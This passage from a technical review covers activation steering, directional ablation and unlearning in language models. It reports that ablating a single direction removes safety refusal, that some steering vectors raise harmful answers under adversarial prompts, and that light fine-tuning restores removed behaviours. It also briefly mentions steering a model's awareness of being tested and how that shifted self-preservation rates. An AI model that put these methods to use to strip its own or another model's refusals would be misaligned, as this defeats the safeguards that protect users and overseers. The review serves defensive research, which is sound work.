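Ablating one direction was enough to remove safety refusal in both models. Several methods of fitting the direction worked about equally well. The directions they found probably overlap or lie on a single chain, because if they were redundant pathways, each able to replace the others, ablating just one would leave refusal in place. Principal component analysis worked in Qwen but not in Llama. It subtracts the average difference between the two sets of examples before looking for directions. That average is the ordinary steering vector, so the method may have discarded the direction that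 controls refusal.

None of the subspaces tested, with up to five directions, captured general refusal. In Llama, the effect of adding directions levelled off at about three, and ablating them did not work. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals, but with three or five directions the text became less coherent and the success score fell. Five random directions in a stream of 2,000 dimensions would hold only 0.25% of an activation's squared length on average. The damage from removing so few directions suggests that the fitted ones also carry information the model needs for other purposes.

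The directions for safety refusal had little effect on general refusal, so tests on harmful requests can't show how an edit will affect other refusals. The evidence that general refusal needs more than five directions is weaker. The researchers fitted the general-refusal directions to completed answers, and the activation at the end of an answer may reflect a refusal without having caused it, so a different set of five might work better. The results also come from two fairly small models and may not hold for others.

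### How an early edit changes what a later edit acts on

Steering at several layers is more complicated than applying the same edit several times. A vector added at one layer changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may reduce the change or amplify it. Suppose an editor adds 10 units along the same direction at four layers, and the computation between one edit and the next multiplies whatever has built up by g. After the fourth edit, the total is

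10 × (1 + g + g² + g³)

This is 29.5 units if g is 0.8, 40 if g is 1, and 53.7 if g is 1.2. The same four edits can therefore give quite different doses in two models. Values of g below 1 seem plausible in many models, because Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers wrote partly opposite vectors in five of seven model families.

The effect of directional ablation doesn't build up in this way. Once the component along a direction is zero, ablating that direction again does nothing unless a layer in between has written the component back.

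Later vectors may also suit the edited model poorly, because editors usually compute every vector from the unedited one. Once the first edit is in place, the second acts on activations that the unedited model might never produce. Computing the second vector with the first edit switched on should help, for the same reason that searching for backups works better after the first ablation.

### CircuitSteer and its control

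CircuitSteer chooses steering vectors meant to work together across layers. It uses sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama 3.1 8B. It links a feature at one of these layers to a feature at the next if both are active on the same prompts and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. It then keeps up to 30 links that occur more often on prompts with the target behaviour than on contrasting prompts, and averages the linked features at each layer into one steering vector. The 0.1 threshold allows angles of up to about 84 degrees but still excludes most chance matches, because random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have similarities of only about ±0.02.

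Saadatinia and colleagues compared this with eight other methods on four tasks in each model. They checked fluency with perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable. A result counted only if the behaviour score fell by at least 0.02 and perplexity stayed between 0.01 and 1.5 times its normal value.

| Task | CircuitSteer | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxic web text | 0.113 | 0.119 (ITI) |
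| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.072 | 0.027 (ITI) |
| Gemma, anger | 0.135 | 0.230 (ITI) |
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.057 | None qualified |
| Llama, toxic web text | 0.128 | 0.125 (SAE-SSV) |
| Llama, toxic comments | 0.034 | 0.077 (ITI) |
| Llama, anger | 0.091 | 0.147 (RepE) |
| Llama, sycophancy | 0.156 | 0.356 (ITI) |

ITI, or inference-time intervention, edits 20 attention heads. SAE-SSV steers one layer with sparse-autoencoder features, and RepE adds a direction fitted to contrasting examples.

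According to the paper's abstract, CircuitSteer gives "strictly more robust and effective" control than static single-point interventions. The table supports the claim of robustness, since CircuitSteer was the only method with a qualifying result on every task, but not the claim of effectiveness, since it had the largest effect on only three of the eight tasks. On sycophancy in Llama, ITI had more than twice CircuitSteer's effect and kept perplexity closer to the baseline (1.03 times, against 1.37). An instruction in the prompt also had a larger effect than CircuitSteer, at 0.202.

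ITI acts on 20 heads, so its result does not support single-site edits. But a version of CircuitSteer restricted to one layer also beat the full version on this task, by 0.193 to 0.128 at a fixed multiplier. In Gemma, the full version did better, and only it gave a qualifying result on sycophancy.

To test whether the choice of vectors matters or only the number of layers, the researchers applied ordinary steering at CircuitSteer's own layers. The table shows the fall in toxicity in Gemma, with relative perplexity in brackets:

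| Layers steered | CircuitSteer | Ordinary steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 (0.75) | 0.101 (1.31) |
| 2 | 0.055 (0.84) | 0.101 (2.67) |
| 3 | 0.071 (0.97) | 0.101 (3.83) |
| 4 | 0.086 (0.92) | 0.101 (6.37) |

Adding layers helped CircuitSteer, but with ordinary steering it only made the text worse. Both methods used the same multiplier, but their vectors may differ in length, so they may not have steered equally strongly. Ordinary steering had its full effect at one layer, so it may already have been stronger than necessary.

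In a sweep over doses at the same four layers in Gemma, ordinary steering reduced toxicity by up to 0.232, twice CircuitSteer's best result. But only one of its six non-zero doses kept perplexity in the accepted range, while all six of CircuitSteer's did. On sycophancy, none of the ordinary doses did, compared with three of CircuitSteer's. The careful choice of vectors therefore made more doses usable but did not increase steering's largest effect.

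The results in Llama are less favourable to CircuitSteer. At the same layers, ordinary steering cut toxicity by 0.100 and left perplexity at 29% to 72% of normal, while CircuitSteer cut toxicity by 0.082 to 0.099 and left perplexity at only 6% to 10% of normal. Saadatinia and colleagues associate values near zero with repetitive or collapsed text, although they set the cut-off at 1%.

### Steering at every layer

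Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (*First-Order Steering*, 2026) derived steering vectors for every layer from fine-tuning. They trained small weight changes that made a model use analogies, bullet points or archaic language. For each style, they calculated how a small amount of the weight change would shift the activations at each layer, and used the average shift over many prompts as that layer's steering vector. Because the vectors for all layers come from one weight change, they should fit together better than vectors computed separately.

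The table shows how often answers had the requested styles, averaged over tests with one, two and three styles at a time:

| Model | One layer | All layers | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 7.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 20.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 11.1 |

Steering at all layers clearly improved Qwen's results, made little difference to Gemma's and worsened Mistral's. Most of Mistral's decline came from analogies, which fell from 16.6% to 0.3%, while bullet points stayed at about 64%.

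The last column measures how evenly the steering is spread over the layers. If p is each layer's share of the total squared length of the vectors, the effective number of layers is 1 divided by the sum of p². This is 10 when ten layers have equal shares and 1 when a single layer has the whole total. It doesn't predict which models benefit, since Mistral's value lies between those of the two models that improved. The comparison is also imperfect because the two conditions used weight changes from different training runs and the style classifiers did not score fluency. Layer choices will have to be tested on the model in question.

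### Limits on activations and outputs

An activation cap sets a maximum for the component along a direction and leaves everything below it alone. For a direction v of length 1 and a limit τ,

h' = h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

Here is what three kinds of edit do to components of different sizes:

| Original component | Subtract 8 | Ablate | Cap at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
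| 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Subtraction is the only edit here that drives weak signals far below zero. Capping changes only signals above a set limit, so it should do less damage on prompts where the behaviour is absent. Its effect also doesn't build up over layers, because a second cap acts only if something has pushed the signal back over the limit. But a cap doesn't affect pathways that don't use the direction, and a signal just under the limit may still be enough to produce the behaviour.

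An editor could set each limit so that 5% of ordinary tokens exceed it. With caps at eight layers, the edit would change at least one layer's activations on 34% of ordinary tokens if the layers exceeded their limits independently, and on as few as 5% if they always did so together. These properties follow from the formula, which doesn't show how much behaviour a cap removes for a given loss of coherence. Neither Saadatinia and colleagues nor Kunda and colleagues compared caps with added vectors.

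Another option is to limit how far steering can change the output. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, increased models' attention to the instructions in a prompt, starting by editing every layer. At each step, their method checks whether the unedited model gave the edited model's top token a reasonable probability. If not, it removes the edits from the least influential half of the edited layers and tries again. If no version passes, it uses the unedited model's prediction.

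One test used arithmetic problems with a required answer format. Two older attention-steering methods raised correct formatting from 79.2% to about 99%, but correct answers fell from 82.7% to 48.1% with one and 38.0% with the other. With the check, 99.1% of answers had the right format and 86.9% were correct. Worked examples in the prompt did about as well on this task (98.9% and 87.1%), but not on the other benchmarks.

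This check suits instructions that the model is already inclined to follow, but not the removal of a behaviour it strongly favours. Suppose an unedited model gives an insult a probability of 95% and a polite word 2%. A rule that accepts only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token would reject the polite word and bring back the insult.

### Interference between vectors

Steering for two behaviours at once usually weakens both. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, and an editor adds them at the same layer with doses a and b. The total along the first vector is a + bc. With both doses at 10 and a similarity of −0.3, the total along each vector is 7 instead of 10.

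Subbiah and colleagues tested pairs of vectors for writing styles. Average style scores were 15.7 to 40.1 points lower (out of 100) than with one vector, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. The paper describes this as a reduction of at least 15%, but relative to the single-vector scores, the reduction was 22% to 52%.

Dilution causes part of this loss. Two of their methods average the vectors, so when two are combined, each gets half its dose. With four, each gets a quarter, and if the vectors are equally long and at right angles, their average is only half as long as a single vector. This would explain why adding vectors with one of these methods made the text more coherent but the styles weaker. Putting the vectors at different layers avoids dilution, since each keeps its full dose. Style scores still fell by 26.6 points in Qwen and 18.9 in Llama, and coherence dropped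 below 50 in both, so the vectors also interfere in other ways.

Two vectors for the same behaviour are more likely to point in similar directions, so adding both can steer the model too strongly. For example, if two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding both with a coefficient of 10 moves the activations 15 units along each vector.

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, suggest that the problem with steering several attributes at once is the assumption that their vectors can be added together. They trained one non-linear classifier to recognise all the target attributes in a model's activations, then used its gradient on each input to choose the direction of the edit. In three model families, this controlled several attributes more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

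Combining weight changes may work better still. When Kunda and colleagues merged them, the requested styles appeared in 92.4% of cases in Qwen, 78.9% in Mistral and 68.5% in Gemma, compared with 81.2%, 35.4% and 34.3% for vectors at all layers. A weight change can affect each prompt differently, whereas a steering vector adds the same thing every time. However, a weight edit is harder to remove than a vector.

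### Side effects as a limit on dose

An editor can raise the steering strength until a side effect becomes unacceptable, as doctors often do with doses in early cancer drug trials. The editor has to measure more than fluency, because a model can still write fluently while becoming more biased or easier to manipulate.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models with 17 datasets. They steered harmfulness, hallucination and bias, and measured what happened to everything else. Their score for side effects, called entanglement, is

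entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

where the average covers all datasets outside the target. Squaring gives large changes more weight, but one number can still hide them. If 15 scores change by 2 points and one by 40, entanglement is 10.2, almost the same as if all 16 had changed by 10. It also counts improvements as side effects. An editor therefore needs a separate limit for each important behaviour as well as the overall figure.

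Scores for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, worsened most, by up to 76%. Reasoning hardly changed. Some side effects went in opposite directions in different models. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

Editing more layers did not always worsen the trade-off between effect and entanglement. For bias, ablating a direction throughout the model achieved 5.2 to 6.8 units of effect per unit of entanglement, compared with 2.0 to 4.1 for a method that edits one layer and resets the component along the direction to a reference value. Neither method was consistently better for hallucination, and both made hallucination worse in Gemma. A weak edit can also have a high ratio if its side effects are even weaker, so the ratio should be interpreted together with the size of the effect.

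Siu and colleagues normally screened out vectors that changed the model's predictions too much on neutral prompts. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that met a trigger condition recovered much of the loss and still worked, except for bias. The bias prompts probably resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the trigger, so steering switched on too often. Even with a trigger, steering Llama not to contradict its source text made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

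In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, and tested them on harmful requests. Under simple adversarial prompts, some vectors raised the share of harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50.

In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in this effect under one type of adversarial prompt. Vectors that pointed against refusal led to more harmful answers. A vector that pointed towards refusal also made Qwen models refuse more harmless requests.

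An editor can apply directional ablation to the steering vector itself to remove its overlap with the refusal direction before using it. In the models where overlap had been a good predictor, this typically reduced the vector's effect on harmful answers by only 15% to 25%. A vector with a similarity of −0.3 to the refusal direction keeps 95% of its length after the correction. Li and colleagues suggest that what remains may act on other refusal directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed component. Overlap is therefore a useful warning sign, but removing it doesn't make a vector safe, so an editor still has to test refusal with steering switched on.

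Side effects are a particular problem when the target is evaluation awareness, because the experimenter steers one behaviour to measure another. One of Li and colleagues' vectors made a model more likely to describe itself accurately as a text model, but it also pointed against the refusal direction and reduced refusals of harmless requests. Subtracting a similar vector to suppress test awareness could therefore make a model refuse more, even if the model still recognised the test.

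Side effects might also explain why Qwen3-30B-Thinking had a lower rate of self-preservation whether it was steered towards awareness or away from it. A good control would be a vector with the same size and the same overlap with refusal, but no connection to testing. If it changes the results equally, the experiment gives no evidence about the effect of awareness. This control is more important when more directions or layers are added to suppress awareness more completely, since each one can affect the measured behaviour directly.

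### Choosing a combination under a coherence budget

Subbiah and colleagues' results for pairs of styles show how a fixed budget can decide between combinations. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

| Method | Qwen style | Qwen coherence | Llama style | Llama coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove overlap, then add | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Use different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned doses | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
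| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

If the budget requires an average coherence of at least 75, the level the researchers used when tuning single vectors, only the last two methods qualify. Of these, layer 20 has the higher style score in both models, though in Llama it scores 7.3 points lower on style than the first method. With a minimum of 50, which is common in other work according to the paper, the first method would be the choice in Llama, and the choice in Qwen would stay the same. The editor should therefore set the budget before seeing the results.

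The winning intervention in Qwen scores only 0.9 points above the coherence threshold of 75, with a standard error of 3.5. There is roughly a 40% chance that its true coherence is below the threshold, so it needs a retest on new prompts or a slightly lower dose. The winning intervention in Llama exceeds the threshold by 12.6 points. The researchers tried only one dose at this layer, so a higher one might express the styles more strongly and still keep coherence above the threshold.

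The average also hides a gap between the two styles, which at layer 20 scored 63.0 and 49.7 in Qwen, and 55.8 and 42.6 in Llama. If each style had to reach 50, no method would qualify in Qwen. In Llama, only using different layers would qualify, with scores of 55.2 and 50.7, but its coherence of 47.7 is far below the minimum the budget allows. The editor would have to give the weaker vector a larger share of the dose to meet both requirements, or else steer only one style.

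## Keeping a removed behaviour from returning

An edit that passes its first tests can still fail later in two ways, each of which needs its own test. A model can return to the original behaviour within a single response, even while a steering vector is switched on, much as a cell recovers through feedback. Further training can also change the weights so that the edit stops working, which corresponds to acquired resistance.

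### Recovery within a response

Self-repair happens within one forward pass, but a response takes hundreds of passes, each of which can draw on the text written so far. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested whether models recover from steering during an answer. The researchers asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and steered each answer with a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic. For each feature, they chose a steering strength at which first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Another language model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

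Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved theirs in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 responses without steering included a restart. In one example, steering with a feature for body positions led the 70B model to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to a law of optics.

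Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering vector itself. When the same model was given the opening of a steered answer without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. The vector also makes recovery harder. With steering still on, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded.

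It is less clear how the model stays on topic after a restart, with the vector still pushing it away. The researchers took 447 episodes of recovery and scored steered text under three conditions:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic text to continue from | 8.7 |
| Continuing on-topic text as long as the model's own correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

Having on-topic text to continue from explains a little under half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal mechanism or from the wording of the correction. Selection may also have contributed, because a restart counted as a recovery only if it improved the answer, and the comparison texts didn't have to pass a similar test.

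The researchers also found 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting all of them to zero cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce recovery. Most restarts remained, so either the set is incomplete or other components can also trigger them. Adding a prompt instruction to get back on track after going off topic had a much larger effect, raising restarts to 31.7% and successful ones to 14.8%. A steering vector that works with a short test prompt may therefore work less well if the system prompt includes an instruction for the model to check its own answers.

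This evidence all comes from steering towards irrelevant topics at one layer, and the judge counted only explicit restarts. Nobody has run the same experiment on a safety behaviour. An answer without flattery looks normal, so the model may have nothing to correct. A model seems more likely to recover evaluation awareness, because the clues that a conversation is a test stay in the prompt.

### The forecast that steering will stop working

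The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that the range of useful doses will shrink as models improve, until any vector strong enough to work also makes the text incoherent. It describes attempts to make Gemma 3 models answer that a caracara (a falcon) is an owl, with the same doses tested on five simple coding problems. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at doses that did little harm to their code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The three smaller models showed the same trend on two more questions.

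This is thin evidence for a general forecast because it comes from three questions with one simple vector each, and the author thinks inserting a specific false fact is probably harder than most steering. The author also suspects that larger models recall facts through more redundant circuits spread across more layers. If so, the result is mainly evidence against using a single vector, and one commenter recommended steering at more layers. Another objected that steering methods may improve along with the models. The author reasonably replied that a safety plan would then depend on someone continually finding better methods.

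Steering still reduced toxicity in Qwen3.5-27B, especially when applied at several layers, so it would be too early to abandon it. But an editor should measure the range of useful steering strengths again on each new model.

### Why a little training can undo an edit

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove some knowledge or behaviour from a model. In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the unlearned model on part of the removed material and measure how much of the rest comes back.

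Suppose a model's unwanted answer has a logit 5 higher than the alternative, and unlearning adds a component that lowers it by 8. The model stops giving the answer, but the mechanism that produced the original 5 is still there. Fine-tuning can restore the answer just by weakening the new component, whereas in a model that had never learned the answer, it would have to build the whole mechanism. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call such a component an inhibitor in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They suggest that one inhibitor often suppresses all the removed material, which would explain why fine-tuning on some removed facts also restores others.

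Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model that behaves well after an edit can still have the capacity the edit was meant to remove. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until the two models' predictions were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised model trained to copy the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models had nearly the same outputs before fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what was left in the weights.

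The weight-editing version of directional ablation probably has the same weakness. It stops components from writing along one direction, but the layers that detect harmful requests still work, so further training could restore the removed behaviour just by giving those layers another way to influence the output.

### Edits that relearning doesn't reverse

In drug terms, an inhibitor that covers every target is vulnerable to cross-resistance, because one change removes its whole effect. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) traced this weakness in model edits to where the edits fall. It examined the directions along which a model's activations vary most when the model reads the material to be removed. For hazardous biology, these directions represented very common words and broad topics such as viruses. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variation in activations on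 ordinary text in Llama 3.1 8B.

Among the directions analysed, four common unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of their weight change into the 50 most prominent, and a simulated relearning run put 34% there. Unlearning and relearning therefore largely changed the same things in the model. RepSelect shrinks the part of each update that lies along the most prominent directions, leaving about 6% of its weight change in those 50.

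RepSelect was compared with five other methods on three models and five datasets, including ones for sycophancy and abusive answers. Each method stopped once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed amount. After ten rounds of relearning, RepSelect still lowered the average probability of each token in the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the next best method did.

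Such ratios get large when the other method's remaining effect is close to zero. On abusive answers, other methods did as well as RepSelect at first but lost all of their effect after relearning, while RepSelect still reduced the per-token probability by about 13%. Over a 50-token answer, that leaves about 0.1% of the original probability (0.87⁵⁰). However, this figure is for one particular wording, and a model can be abusive in many others, so the share of abusive answers after relearning would be a better measure.

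Sondej and colleagues also found that it helps to bring out a hidden behaviour before removing it. They first trained a temporary add-on that made the model show the behaviour, computed the edit with the add-on active, and then discarded the add-on. Skipping this step lost 14% to 66% of the benefit for sycophancy, abuse and facts about real people. An edit can't target something that isn't active, and searching for backups after the first ablation helps for a similar reason. Longer unlearning removed more of the behaviour at first but left less of the effect after relearning, so the edit with the best initial score may not be the most durable.

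Researchers disagree somewhat about what else makes an edit last. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compared updates that treat each weight matrix as a whole with updates that scale every weight separately. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the removed text, models edited with whole-matrix updates reproduced less of the removed text under every unlearning objective tested. One of the methods, RMU, pushes activations at one layer towards a random direction when the model reads the unwanted material. The paper tentatively attributes RMU's result to the whole-matrix version having moved the model's internal activity further from the original. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues instead that resistance to relearning depends on how the removed and retained material relate in the model, which is closer to the explanation behind RepSelect.

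### Layered unlearning

Qian and colleagues tried to replace the single inhibitor with several. They split the material into groups A, B and C and unlearned it in stages:

1. Remove A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Remove A and B while keeping C.
3. Remove all three.

The first stage has to create an inhibitor for A alone, because the model must still answer questions about B and C. Later stages can add inhibitors that cover A and B, or all three groups. Fine-tuning on C should then remove only the last inhibitor and leave A suppressed.

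The test used a 7-billion-parameter model and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. RMU was the basic unlearning method. The table shows accuracy after the model relearned through fine-tuning on either questions or plain text.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Ordinary, questions | Layered, questions | Ordinary, text | Layered, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
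| C | A | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| B | A | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| A | B | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| A | C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Layering protected A almost completely when the model relearned C from questions, and partly when it relearned C from text. It gave C no useful protection when the model relearned A. Every inhibitor covers A, so fine-tuning on A can weaken all of them, just as one mutation can cause resistance to several drugs. With a different unlearning method, SimNPO, layering gave weaker protection, but it protected both A and C.

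The stages are sequential, but each one continues to suppress the earlier groups. However, fine-tuning on a mixture of the removed material would include some of group A and could undo all the removals. Editors should therefore put in group A the material that matters most and is least likely to appear in later training data.

The method still only blocks the behaviour. It also gets harder to tune as the number of groups grows, because the model has to distinguish each group from every other. Three groups make 3 pairs to distinguish, and ten make 45.

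### Distilling an edited model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues unlearned a capability in the teacher and then distilled the teacher into a student with random weights. The student learned what the teacher still did, but nothing in its training required it to build the mechanisms that had been suppressed in the teacher. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, the students learned the removed skill much more slowly than their teachers relearned it, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without that skill.

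How well the distilled student resists relearning depends on its teacher. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the skills it should have kept, compared with 80% for the best method, and 6.8% on the skills it should have lost, compared with 1.3%. The student distilled from the RMU teacher was also less resistant to relearning.

Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They set the new weights to

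θ' = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the original to discard. With α = 0.6, for example, a weight of 2 shrinks to 0.8 before the noise is added. Larger values of α made relearning slower and repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of a model trained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the compute, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

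The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model. It made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

The student's starting weights also matter because of subliminal learning, in which a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*). *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that this does not occur when teacher and student come from different base models.

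Distillation can also transmit skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) started with a teacher that had learned to turn certain inputs into four numbers. It trained a student on the teacher's answers to other prompts, after removing anything with digits or words from the original task. The student learned much of the skill when it copied the teacher's full probabilities, but not when it saw only the words the teacher had chosen. Unlearning usually leaves some capacity in the teacher, so an editor who wants to remove it should train a fresh student rather than a copy of the same model.

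Steering can be passed on in the same way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that student models trained on text from a steered model learned the steering vector itself. This could make a run-time edit permanent, but if the student starts as a copy of the original model, the behaviour is still only blocked, not removed.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

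One way to keep a behaviour from returning is to filter the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter, a list of keywords, removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

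One study compared data filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the originals. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on filtering. However, a filtered model could still answer a question if the prompt contained a passage with the answer, and circuit breaking mostly prevented this.

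Combining the two safeguards covered the weaknesses of each, as combining two drugs does when no single mutation confers resistance to both. But none of the models resisted fine-tuning and helpful documents together. The comparison fails here because a tumour cell would need two rare mutations to resist both drugs, while an attacker can deliberately use both methods.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in compute. The model filtered by words and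 phrases could still learn to refuse medical questions, and after the same refusal training it declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions.

Data filters miss some of the text they are meant to remove, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found a way to limit the effect of that text. They reserved part of a network for biology and let text labelled as biology change only that part. After training, they set that part to zero. In a smaller test with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text also mostly changed the part reserved for Spanish. The method prevents redundancy by design, because it gives the knowledge a single location that an editor can remove.

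Both studies measured how much fine-tuning it took to recover the performance of an ordinary model, and both used RMU for comparison:

| Study | Method | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Filtering documents | 1.5 |
| Rathi and Radford | Not training on medical tokens, but leaving them visible | 3 |
| Rathi and Radford | Hiding medical tokens completely | 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Filtering biology articles | 6.5 |
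| Shilov and colleagues | Also filtering related subjects | 7.1 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Reserved part set to zero | 7.1 |

Every other method lasted longer than RMU, but document filtering's advantage was 1.5 times in one study and 6.5 times in the other. The studies used different subjects, filters and model sizes, so the ratios don't transfer well. Rathi and Radford also found that RMU's disadvantage grew with model size.

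These methods suit knowledge better than tendencies. Medical facts appear in recognisable passages, but a model could learn to flatter people from millions of ordinary conversations. These methods also have to be in place before training, so someone editing an existing model can't use them.

### Slow relearning or slow learning

A model that hardly responds to training will pass any relearning test, but it will also be useless to anyone who wants to fine-tune it for something else. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examines defences against relearning that simulate a round of fine-tuning, then train the model to keep the removed material suppressed afterwards while its other answers stay close to those of a reference model. If the reference is the model from before the simulated fine-tuning, the defence also trains the model to reverse the useful effects of fine-tuning.

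They solved this by applying the same simulated change to the reference. On average, this reduced recovery by about 30 percentage points after fine-tuning on removed material and by 9.9 points after harmless fine-tuning, and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points. With the old reference, relearning was about equally low, so a relearning test alone would not have revealed the difference, but the model learned new tasks less well than it had without any defence.

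### A test schedule for an edit meant to last

Recovery is easiest to compare between edits as a share of what the edit removed:

recovery = (rate after training − rate after edit) / (rate before edit − rate after edit)

If a model flatters users in 60% of answers before an edit, 10% after it and 35% after further training, recovery is 50%, because half of the reduction has been reversed. The best control is a model that never had the behaviour, given the same training. If the edited model recovers the behaviour much faster than the control learns it, the edit did not remove all of the model's capacity for it.

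Some recovery tests need no training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes random sampling among its tests, because a model that never ranks the removed answer first may still produce it occasionally. Another test is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. If the stored values are 0.1 apart, an edit that moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 disappears, because both round to 0.5. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that unlearned models generally retained more of the targeted information at 4 bits per weight than at 8.

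An editor should set the acceptable rate for each test in advance and run them in this order, since the later ones take more compute:

| Stage | Test | If the behaviour returns |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the edit | Sample many long answers and score the beginning and end separately | Add a target or adjust the dose |
| With realistic prompts | Use the real system prompt, then add worked examples and relevant documents | Restrict what the prompt can contain, or add a second safeguard |
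| After compression | Repeat at 8 and 4 bits | Release only the versions that pass |
| After harmless fine-tuning | Train on the data that users are likely to use | Repeat the edit after each round of training |
| After related fine-tuning | Train on part of the removed material, as questions and as plain text, and test on the rest | Distil into a fresh model, or don't release the weights |

The editor should also train the model on an unrelated new task. If the model learns that task unusually slowly, a good result in the last row is weak evidence about the edit. The editor should run both kinds of fine-tuning for several different numbers of steps, including well beyond what is expected in use, because a safeguard that lasts a hundred steps may fail by a thousand. For a run-time edit, the editor should also check after any training that the old vector still matches the behaviour's direction,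 which may have moved.

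## Building a behaviour into several pathways

Redundancy makes a behaviour harder to remove, which helps developers who want to keep it. A model that refuses dangerous requests should still refuse when a prompt has odd wording or some components stop working. Ordinary safety training often makes refusal depend on a few attention heads, one direction in the model's activations or the first words of the reply. Several changes to training spread refusal across more pathways, though they have drawbacks.

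### Why training concentrates a behaviour

Training favours whatever gets the examples right. For refusal, the simplest solution is to change how replies begin, and learning to open with a refusal phrase is almost enough to make a model look safe. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2% to 16% when the researchers started its reply with a refusal phrase.

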